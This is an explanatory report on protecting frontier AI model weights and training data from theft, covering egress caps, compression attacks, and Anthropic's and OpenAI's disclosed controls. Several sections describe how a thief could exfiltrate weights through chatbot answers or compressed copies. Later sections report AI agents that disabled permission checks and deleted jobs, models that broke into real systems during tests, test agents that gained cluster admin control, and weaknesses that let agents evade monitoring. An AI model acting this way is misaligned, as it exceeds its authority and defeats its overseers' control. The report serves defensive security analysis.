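A thief who can't get the key may still take the encrypted checkpoint. A two-terabyte checkpoint fits on one hard disk, and the thief can keep it until they get the key or can break the encryption. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting data this way, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

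Waiting for AES to be broken seems unlikely to help someone who has stolen an encrypted checkpoint. Quantum computers, the usual worry, threaten the public-key methods that two computers use to agree on a key or verify a signature. The cryptographer Valsorda explains in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* that they do not threaten AES or its key sizes.

The thief has a better chance if he recorded the checkpoint while it travelled between two sites. That data is also encrypted with AES or a similar cipher, but the two ends usually agree on the key first, using a public-key method. If that method is broken in five years, the thief can use the recording to recover the key and decrypt the weights. A company can prevent this only for future transfers, by using post-quantum key exchange, which relies on different mathematics.

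Losing an encrypted checkpoint can still do harm, because somebody may steal the key later. The company can prevent this by moving the checkpoint to new keys and destroying every copy of the old ones before the thief can reach them, but backups of the keys make this harder.

A stored copy also loses value as newer models overtake it. An old model could still be worth decrypting if it was trained on secret material or if the thief wanted to study how a rival's later models might behave.

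### What the December 2026 disclosures establish

On 2 December 2026, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed.

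None of these statements mentions a specific algorithm. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. But Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's assessment apparently concerned research Anthropic had already published, not the undisclosed findings.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA guidance accompanying the advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used public-key method, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him the same about P-256, one of these curves, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people. The guidance also tells operators of classified networks to remove some methods that are common on websites,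 according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. But Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

For checkpoints in storage, the recommended move to post-quantum standards is more informative than the guesses. Those standards replace the methods for agreeing on keys and signing but leave AES in place, and a post-quantum connection still encrypts its data with a cipher like AES. If the companies had found a serious weakness in AES, moving to the new standards would not fix it. The disclosures therefore give no reason to think that a stolen encrypted disk has become readable, though nobody outside the companies can rule it out without a named algorithm.

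The one public AI result on AES is much more limited. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a shortened version of the cipher that affected no system in production. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack targeted seven rounds of AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Full AES-128 has ten rounds, and AES-256 has fourteen.

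The systems around the stored file would be more exposed if Valsorda is right. Intel's processors sign their attestations with P-256, and most hardware security keys use it to sign employee logins. Someone who could compute the private key from the public one would have a working signing key, as Storm-0558 did, without having to steal it from the company. The calculation may still be enormous and expensive, which would fit the agencies' statement that there is no immediate threat, but a state might pay for it to forge one important signature.

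Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum methods over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems before then.

### Fine-tuning data

Encryption protects fine-tuning data less well than it protects weights, because people have to read the data. A server can load weights without anyone seeing them, but a doctor who grades a model's medical answers needs the text on her screen. Confidential computing can protect the data during training, but not while she is grading.

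The outside firms that handle the data also have their own keys. A developer may encrypt its copy strongly but send the same files to a labelling firm that stores them on a shared drive. Anyone with the firm's passwords can then read them, so hackers who break into the firm, as they did at Mercor, do not need to attack the developer's encryption.

A developer can keep control of the keys by having contractors work in an online workspace that it runs, instead of sending them files. The workspace decrypts one example at a time and records who opened it. These records can reveal theft because each contractor normally opens only a small share of the data. If 500 contractors divide up a million examples of 10,000 characters, each contractor needs only 2,000 examples, or about 20 megabytes. Opening 50,000 would suggest that an account had been stolen, and the workspace can stop each account at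 2,500. An intruder would then need hundreds of accounts to get the whole set. The intruder could still copy what each account is allowed to see, and supervisors who check other people's work need higher limits.

This arrangement is less convenient for the developer, since labelling firms have their own tools and may refuse to work without them. Files that do have to be sent usually cross the public internet, so a thief can record them to decrypt later more easily than a checkpoint that stays in one building. The recording may also stay useful longer than the weights, because a thief can use a well-made set of medical questions and graded answers to train a newer model. Post-quantum key exchange would protect those deliveries, but the labelling firm has to install it too.

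## Getting terabytes out: calculations and experiments on egress limits

A thief who has got past the encryption still has to move the checkpoint to a computer he controls. How long this takes is a simple division:

time = bytes to steal ÷ bytes per second the thief can send out

The speed in this formula is the speed the thief can use, which may be much lower than the data centre's connection can carry. It depends on how much the company's equipment lets through and how much the thief will risk sending. Network engineers usually quote speeds in bits, and a byte has eight bits, so a connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second.

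| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 23 days |
| Checkpoint compressed 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 1.4 days |
| Fine-tuning data | 10 gigabytes | 8 seconds | 2.8 hours |

At the higher speed, the theft takes little longer than the 20 minutes the water utility's security staff needed to cut off the last of three infected workstations. Twenty-three days gives defenders a real chance, but the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data went undetected for 122 days. To make the transfer last two years, a company would have to limit it to about 32 kilobytes per second, or 2 kilobytes per second if the thief compresses the weights by a factor of 16.

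### Watching outgoing data and capping it

Egress monitoring means watching outgoing data for an unusual volume, destination or content. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) proposed checking content with a language model that scores how surprising the text of each outgoing message is. Ordinary answers are fairly predictable, while weights written out as text look like gibberish and get a high score. A thief can evade such a filter by disguising the data as natural prose, and can evade a check on volume by sending the data slowly. Monitoring also fails if no alarm goes off or nobody acts on it. In CISA's exercise at a federal agency, 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon did not set off an alarm.

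An egress cap is a fixed limit on how fast data can leave, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. At one megabyte per second, at most 86 gigabytes can leave each day, even if the thief controls every server in the building. A cap is also easy to check. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg (2026) thinks enforcing one should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable that can't carry data any faster. But a software limit is only as safe as the machine that runs it, so the stronger designs use separate hardware that the servers cannot reconfigure.

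A cap on egress makes monitoring more useful because it gives staff longer to notice the theft. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering the thief each day. He then has about a 30% chance of finishing a 23-day transfer undiscovered, but a 93% chance of finishing one that takes 1.4 days.

Ryan Greenblatt's February 2024 blog post for Redwood Research, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, made a detailed case for capping outgoing data, though he expected the basic idea was already well known. In May 2024, RAND included hardware limits on outgoing data among its measures for SL4. Anthropic has since introduced egress controls. In the SL5 Standard of March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues required a hardware-enforced cap, meant to prevent weight theft even if every other measure fails. They still want companies to monitor traffic, and the US government control on which they based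 the cap requirement also calls for regular tests in which somebody tries to get data out.

The cap protects weights only if they are much larger than the enclave's output, so Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep that output small. The company can remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, or combine many results inside the enclave and send out only the total. The protected model can also send a short research plan to weaker models outside the enclave, which then carry it out.

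### How a model's output compares with its size

Greenblatt argued that a company's best model would generate a fairly small amount of output. Training and generating answers both use computing power, and a company that used far more on answers than on training would probably have done better to train a better model. He therefore expected the two amounts to stay within an order of magnitude or two of each other. A common rule for efficient training recommends training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. He concluded that a model might generate roughly as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, but he called this ratio his main uncertainty.

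His example was a future model whose weights take up 100 terabytes and which writes a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people, about 800 trillion tokens in total. If the company could compress each token to a tenth of a bit, all the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The company could then cap the model's total lifetime output below the size of the weights, so that no complete copy could leave through the cable. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that companies could achieve something like this fairly cheaply, and a 60% chance that limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He is not a security expert, and he wrote the post in about four hours.

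The estimate of a tenth of a bit per token now looks optimistic. An experiment with small models in the same post got below one bit per token, but suggested that a tenth was unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up 100 terabytes, the same size as the model.

Weights also seem to have grown less than his example assumed, while use has grown enormously. One reader of Rinberg's post estimated that a frontier model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes and that a large data centre sends out 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day, and Rinberg largely agreed. Both were extrapolating from the few token counts that companies publish, so the figures could easily be several times too high or too low. If a data centre runs the two-terabyte model and sends out one terabyte of text a day, its output matches the size of the weights every two days and reaches 90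 times their size in six months. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size would still leave room for nine complete copies of the weights.

For a popular chatbot, an egress cap can only slow the theft. Greenblatt's stronger hope, that a copy could never leave over the network, is still realistic for a model that works inside the company and sends out little data.

### How far a thief can shrink the weights

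Developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Their compressed models have to work well immediately, which in practice limits compression to about a factor of four. A thief can compress a model further because he can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later on his own chips.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, measured how much compression helps a thief. They split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with a reference to similar patterns in a shared list. They then rebuilt approximate weights from the list and briefly trained the model further to repair it. Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. The repair used one billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of the model's original training data. The scores are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing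 gets about 25%. AQLM is one of the best existing compression methods for models that have to run efficiently.

| Bits per parameter | Approximate reduction | Compressed, then repaired | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | None | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% | 24.1% |

Brown and colleagues also gave the same repair training to a model with random weights. It scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed weights, not the repair training.

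Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, though 14-fold is closer. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about a tenth of its original size, but it had received only a twentieth as much repair training. They nevertheless suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They compressed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 160-fold with very little error in the weights but did not run full tests of the result, so this is weak evidence that a stolen copy of that size would work.

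Sixteen-fold compression, to one bit per parameter, is a sensible assumption for a defender, although nobody has publicly demonstrated it on a frontier model. It would shrink a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter from two terabytes to 125 gigabytes. If the developer already stores the model at one byte per parameter, the thief starts with one terabyte but still ends up with 125 gigabytes.

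### Theft through a chatbot's own answers

Brown and colleagues also calculated how long it would take to steal a model through a public chatbot. Their thief controls the machines that run the model and can read the decrypted weights. The company inspects all outgoing traffic, so he has to hide the data in answers to fake accounts. The formula becomes:

days = size of the compressed weights ÷ (daily output per account × number of accounts × share of the output he can use)

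Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 terabytes. They allow the thief up to 200,000 accounts and up to a tenth of the output. With both at their maximum, the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Original weights | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
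| Also 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending out one image per account per day speeds up the theft about 50 times, more than the 32-fold compression does. The company can avoid this by generating images, voice and video on separate machines that hold no language-model weights, and by limiting the connection between those machines and the ones that hold the weights. Attackers would then have to get the weights out through text alone.

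These times are close to the best a thief could achieve. The small model lost 8 points on the exam at 28-fold compression, so 32-fold would probably do more damage. The thief would also need about eight times the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the thief an 83% chance of success with compressed weights and text alone, but only a 0.2% chance without compression. They use the same detection rate however much the thief sends, and they leave out the computing needed to compress the weights on the company's own machines, which somebody might notice.

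They tested three countermeasures, with mixed results:

- Making the weights harder to compress. They gave a model further training that made its weights look more random. The compressed weights came out only 3 to 10% larger. On a theft that takes 1.4 days, that adds between one and three and a half hours.

- Changing the weights at intervals. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same answers, so a server could keep switching between them. Pieces that the thief copied on Monday would then not fit the ones he copied on Tuesday. But he can convert the pieces to a common form. For one layer, Brown and colleagues recovered usable weights with little extra training. Restoring a whole model this way looked much harder.

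- Hiding a watermark in the weights. The mark records when and where a copy was in use, and adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens without a single error in the recovered message.

Brown and colleagues prefer the watermark because it is cheap and fairly robust. But it does not stop theft, and it helps a company prove where a stolen copy came from only if the company can examine that copy. The tests did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark, and the repair after compression used about 800 times as much training text as the watermark test.

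### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A thief who hides data in a chatbot's answers has to change some of the words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed a way to notice the changes. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If another computer runs the same model with the same prompt and seed, it should get almost exactly the same answer. The check works like this:

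1. Equipment between the model's servers and the internet records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, isolated server takes a random sample of these records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model.
3. The server scores how likely each token is to be an honest result, allowing for small rounding differences between computers.
4. Security staff investigate if too many tokens fail to match.

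Because of rounding differences, more than one token is plausible at a few points in an answer. In the experiments this happened at about 2% of tokens. A careful thief could hide only a little information in his choices at those points without raising suspicion.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, the method reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. At one terabyte of traffic a day, a thief would then need more than 200 days to extract a one-terabyte model, instead of about one day.

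The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. Out of a million honest tokens, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 wrongly flagged and the second 100. Either may be tolerable if the company looks for patterns across many answers instead of investigating each token, but the paper leaves open how to combine the scores. No single rule works well against both a thief who uses one account and a thief who spreads the data thinly over all of them.

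Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server already has the full answer and can evaluate all its tokens in one pass, whereas the original model had to generate them one at a time. The server also needs to check only a sample.

The method depends heavily on the thief not having reached the checking equipment. The logs must be genuine, the checking server must be free of tampering, and the thief must not know which answers it will pick. OpenAI's test agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, and an intruder with that much access might be able to tamper with a checking server inside the same cluster. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest running the checks on separate, almost entirely disconnected hardware, or with software that predates the intrusion. They also assume that data can leave only through the answers, so the method does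 not cover other routes. Prompts the thief chose himself might give him more places to hide data than ordinary conversations did.

The 200-fold slowdown applies only to a thief who wants to stay hidden. Only an egress cap would slow one who doesn't mind being discovered, because he could compromise 10,000 servers and have each send a different small piece of the weights before anybody reacts.

### Compressing legitimate answers

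An egress cap cannot be lower than the traffic that customers need. The company can lower the cap without cutting anybody off if it compresses the model's answers before they leave the protected servers and decompresses them outside. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the title refers to its small Claude model, Haiku, and its large one, Opus.

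One method compresses the text without changing it. The protected servers and a computer outside both have the same small language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The servers send only what is needed to correct its predictions. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size, or to 9% with versions of the small model adapted to particular topics. When software had to choose the version from the customer's prompt alone, the result was 10%. The small model may already be public, so it doesn't matter if a thief steals it. But both sides have to calculate exactly the same predictions, since a tiny rounding difference can garble the rest of a message.

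The company can also ask the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition mathematics, this reduced the text to 3–4% of its original size. The final answers stayed about as accurate, but customers would get terser explanations.

The most extreme method sends ten bits. Haiku, running outside the protected servers, drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus, running inside, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the protected servers can run their own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong but a stronger model could solve, this method corrected 23 to 72% on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

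Those results are less impressive than they look. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. The researchers also gave Opus the correct solutions, which it would not have in real use. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did nearly as well as when Opus answered them, scoring 19% against 23% on school mathematics and 36% against 38% on programming. On the AIME mathematics competition it did better without Opus, 11% against 7%. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving Haiku another look at its work, and little from the ten bits. Rinberg says the method is not ready for production.

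Compressing the text without changing it is the most practical of the three, but the thief can compress too. The table below shows how the methods interact for the two-terabyte checkpoint and a service that sends out one terabyte of text a day.

| Defence | Available to the thief per day | Weights as stored | Weights compressed 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at normal traffic | 1 terabyte | 2 days | 3 hours |
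| Answers compressed 10 times, with a lower cap | 100 gigabytes | 20 days | 30 hours |
| Answers checked against a trusted copy | 5 gigabytes | 400 days | 25 days |

The 16-fold compression of the weights more than cancels the tenfold compression of the answers. The last row applies only while the thief tries to avoid detection. Otherwise, he can send as much as the cap allows. The company also can't multiply the reductions from compression and checking, because both percentages are shares of the same maximum, the information that uncompressed text could carry.

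The first two rows are pessimistic in assuming that the thief can use all the traffic. He would have to replace every customer's answer, and people would soon complain. If he can use only a tenth of the traffic, the theft takes ten times as long, as Rinberg replied to a reader who raised this point. But a real cap would need to be somewhat above normal traffic to allow for busy periods, which would help the thief. Rinberg suggests allowing short bursts but capping the daily total.

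### Several sites and copies held by cloud partners

Egress limits at different sites add up. A thief who gets into ten data centres, each limited to one megabyte per second, can take a different tenth of the two-terabyte checkpoint from each and finish in 2.3 days instead of 23. If the sites share the traffic, the company can set a lower limit at each, but this only restores the original total, so it also needs somebody to watch all the sites together.

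The company also has to send each new version of the model to every data centre that will run it, and that transfer is larger than any useful cap allows. If an administrator can lift the cap, so can an intruder with the administrator's account. Under the SL5 Standard, the weights are instead carried on encrypted disks. This is manageable for an occasional delivery but awkward for training one model across several sites, which normally exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites that train separately and exchange their updates on disks once a day.

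If a cloud company runs the model in its own data centres, it also runs the network, so the developer's egress cap has no effect there. The developer can demand an equivalent cap in the contract and send someone to inspect it. It can also give the partner only a less capable model. Otherwise the thief will look for the copy with the fastest connection.

A limit built around the chips would be easier to inspect than one that depends on how a partner configures its network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connection can carry text answers but not the far larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. They proposed this to check whether a country was secretly training a large model, and they think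 it needs only minor changes to existing technology. This arrangement would also slow the theft of weights, though a thief who controlled many such groups could still take a piece from each.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and proposes a data center designed only for running models. The design strictly separates systems and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The models' answers still have to leave the building, so it also needs a carefully controlled exit for data. RAND says companies could build it today with proven technology. But the software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

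### What a cap on terabytes does not protect

A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the data centre. Greenblatt would give the building a single entrance, search everyone who leaves, and have maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He would also have two or more independent devices count the outgoing data, some from different manufacturers, so that one secretly altered device could not hide a theft. Physical theft would still be possible, but Greenblatt considers it a big improvement if a thief has to resort to it.

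An intruder who controls the company's servers might not need to take the weights. He can run the model there without safeguards and send out only the results, which may be a few pages of text. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than losing the weights, because it ends when the company discovers the intruder, but it could still cause serious damage.

Customised models are also at risk. Many organisations adapt a public model with a file of extra weights called a LoRA adapter, which is typically 10 to 200 megabytes. Anyone can download the public model, so the adapter is the only part worth stealing. Rinberg calculates that an attacker could extract a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours if the organisation allows one gigabyte of outgoing data a day.

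Egress limits fail most clearly for fine-tuning data. The ten-gigabyte set takes 2.8 hours to send at one megabyte per second, and less than an hour if ordinary compression reduces the text to a third. To make sending the uncompressed set take two years, the company would have to cap all outgoing data at about 160 bytes per second, roughly two lines of text. Monitoring individual accounts, or limiting how many examples each contractor can open in an online workspace, is more likely to work than a cap on the whole network. Neither measure protects copies on a labelling firm's own machines, which may have no limit on outgoing data.

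## What companies disclose and outside reviewers find

The lower a developer sets its limit on outgoing data, the more the limit slows a thief. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, but gave no figure in its February 2026 description of them. In much of the public information about weight security, companies likewise name their defences but leave outsiders to guess how strong they are.

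### Anthropic's ten controls

The limits are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's own standard, which is different from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed it. The security measures were meant to protect weights from non-state attackers, and the company expected the first version to have faults.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, which is mostly about whether Claude Opus 4.6 might itself undermine the company's work, lists the main controls at the end. The right-hand column below compares each control with the attacks covered in earlier sections.

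| Control | What Anthropic says it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Make a transfer of weights slower and easier to notice | Compressed copies, several sites |
| Approval by a second employee | Applies to requests for access to weights | Programs that already have access |
| Approved software only | Blocks unknown programs on employees' devices | Servers, flaws in approved programs |
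| Hardware security keys | Make fake login pages much less useful | Stolen sessions |
| Approved devices only | Keep other computers out of systems that hold weights | A hijacked company laptop |
| Storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to outside cloud storage | Other ways out |
| Hourly login for privileged cloud accounts | Shortens the use of stolen credentials | An intruder who stays on the machine |
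| Network segmentation | Limits movement from less sensitive systems | Systems that connect two segments |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual patterns | Alarms that nobody answers |
| Location rules | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks | An intruder already inside an approved one |

Four of these controls (hardware keys, approved devices, hourly logins and location rules) make stolen credentials far less useful to someone working from abroad. They protect less against stage four of the hypothetical intrusion, when the group runs its programs on a server inside the company. Anthropic describes the list of approved software as a control on employees' devices, so it may not cover that server.

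Some of Anthropic's measures go beyond SL3. The newsletter attacksurfaceai notes in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that RAND does not require approved-software lists until SL4. The newsletter also counts Anthropic's limits on outgoing data as progress towards SL4, although Anthropic enforces them in the network and RAND calls for hardware enforcement.

Anthropic also describes a less common precaution, which is to run automatic tests, where appropriate, to check that new infrastructure code has not broken a security rule. For example, a test can confirm that two machines that should not exchange traffic still cannot. Network segmentation tends to weaken as engineers add connections, and a test like this can catch the change on the day somebody makes it.

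The list omits how many people may request access to the weights and how the controls performed under attack. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme broadly with established standards such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors use these standards to check whether a company follows its own security procedures, which is useful but doesn't test its defences against the kind of attack a state would carry out.

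### Whom Anthropic does not claim to stop

ASL-3 excludes two kinds of attacker: a state with capabilities such as new chains of zero-days, and the "sophisticated insider", which Anthropic defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. The term is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill, so an ordinary engineer on the right team qualifies. Anthropic says that defending against both groups "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

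The controls can still hinder these attackers. A dishonest engineer needs a colleague's approval, and a state has to send the weights through a limited connection. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the controls would stop either one. SL3 on RAND's scale should stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a company that doesn't claim to stop its own staff with access to weights is not claiming full SL3.

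In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic repeated both exclusions and added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop such attackers, according to a security blogger's reading of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Faisal describes the passage the same way and adds that Anthropic says it is investing heavily in becoming able to stop them. Anthropic's admission about itself is strong evidence, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. Its statement about competitors is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems.

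Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. It is adding computing power from more providers, whose security varies, and AI is helping attackers improve faster than companies can improve their defences. As Anthropic blocks other ways to copy its models' abilities, including distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

The August report also lists ten controls, but ai.rud.is found that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. In February's list, only the two-person approval carried a note about redacted text. Anthropic has a good reason to hide exceptions, because a thief would start with them, but they are also what an outsider most needs to know. A rule that a second person must approve access to weights would mean much less if a whole category of training jobs were exempt.

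### What the disclosed failures add

Anthropic's accounts of its own mistakes are in some ways more informative than its list of controls. In one case in the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's AI use or the extra agents, so it found out only because the jobs had disappeared. An intruder who copied files would not have left such an obvious sign.

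Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this. But according to ai.rud.is, the company's monitoring of AI use still misses some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters. The case is weaker evidence about human intruders, because Anthropic's security team separately monitors its servers for outside attackers and malicious staff, and might have caught such an intruder.

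Other lapses involved less valuable systems. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic intended, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. attacksurfaceai takes these lapses and the contractors' unauthorised access in April as signs of generally poor security. That may be too harsh a judgment of how the weights are protected, since a sensible company guards them more carefully than its website. Still, two of the three incidents were configuration mistakes, which can also undermine a well-designed system for storing weights.

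In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment, which gave the models internet access. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic noticed the incidents only during a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Because the environment belonged to another company, the incidents are weak evidence about the security of the network that holds the weights, but they suggest that Anthropic cannot rely on noticing unwanted connections at its suppliers.

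A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed some of them by August, according to ai.rud.is. The weaknesses concern AI agents that evade supervision, so finding them does not test whether a foreign hacker could reach saved model weights.

An outside review of the whole Risk Report would be broader. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, to request one and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers how reviewers are chosen and what they can access. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, according to thezvi, who thinks it should do so next time. He was still pleasantly surprised by how much Anthropic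 disclosed voluntarily. If critics treat every such admission as proof of unusual negligence, other companies will have a reason to publish less.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about how its internal barriers failed in July 2026 than about how it normally guards its weights. After that incident, it promised further controls on access to the weights.

OpenAI's standing policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires extra safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach, "Critical" capability in one of the areas it tracks. The rule applies even if OpenAI never releases the model, which is sensible because thieves can steal a model long before customers see it. But attacksurfaceai finds the details vague or missing, including what the extra controls are and when they have to be in place. The rule can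 also miss dangerous models. OpenAI may never evaluate a version made only for internal research, and another version may be riskier than any public model without clearly being Critical.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties its security recommendations to RAND's scale. In 2025 it recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These targets are easier to check than a phrase such as "strong security", but a company can recommend SL4 for a future model without having built the security to meet it.

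Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI were hiring from US intelligence, in OpenAI's case reportedly from the CIA. The head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence about state espionage, said spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. The hiring suggests that the companies take the threat seriously, but it doesn't show outsiders what has changed on their networks.

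### The reviews reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, gives the same rating. Mehta's article says "below" in the summary and "at or below" in the text. The difference matters because a company at SL3 should be able to stop a criminal syndicate, while one below it might not.

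Brianna Rosen, who has researched the defences of both developers and used to work for the National Security Council, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said this was well below what they need against a state like China, and that people had been warning about it for years.

Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

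Anthropic's objection has some merit. To judge whether a company meets SL3, a reviewer has to know whether staff really use the narrow interface to the weights, whether the monitoring works, and how many copies exist. Public documents and interviews may not reveal these things, and an outsider may overlook a defence that the company keeps secret. Lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it does not show that the rating is too low, because internal access can also reveal weaknesses that lower it. OpenAI's own staff did not know that test machines could reach the internet through the package service until the agents used it, and a reviewer with full access might have found that route first.

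The objection also barely changes the main conclusion. In its reports, Anthropic does not claim to stop either states with new zero-days or staff with access to weights. The first exclusion puts it below SL4, and the second is consistent with a rating slightly below SL3. OpenAI has published less, so its rating depends more on the reviewers and the newspaper's sources.

Other estimates are similar. Thiergart had put most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3, and attacksurfaceai puts them at roughly SL3. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates use the same scale and probably much of the same public information. Customers also can't learn from an unpublished review which measures a developer is missing. A company might be below SL3 because it has not vetted its air-conditioning supplier, or because too many engineers can copy the weights, and the second is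 much worse.

### What stronger security would cost

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require companies to isolate systems from outside networks, strengthen controls on suppliers and restrict employees' access. Mehta notes that these measures could slow the development of new models.

Strict security can slow a company's work. On an isolated network, a researcher who needs a new software package has to wait for somebody to check it and bring it in. A labelling firm that fails a security review may take months to replace. If only ten engineers have access to the storage system, the other hundred cannot fix it when it breaks at night. Training runs use very expensive chips, so even short delays cost a lot of money.

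Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies can afford to spend more on security. She says their spending does not match how seriously they describe AI's risks. attacksurfaceai gives a rough idea of the money available by citing investors' valuations of $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $380 billion for Anthropic in February, though a valuation is not cash. More money can pay for more reviewers, which shortens some of the queues, but it cannot by itself shorten the wait for a secure chip or an approved package.

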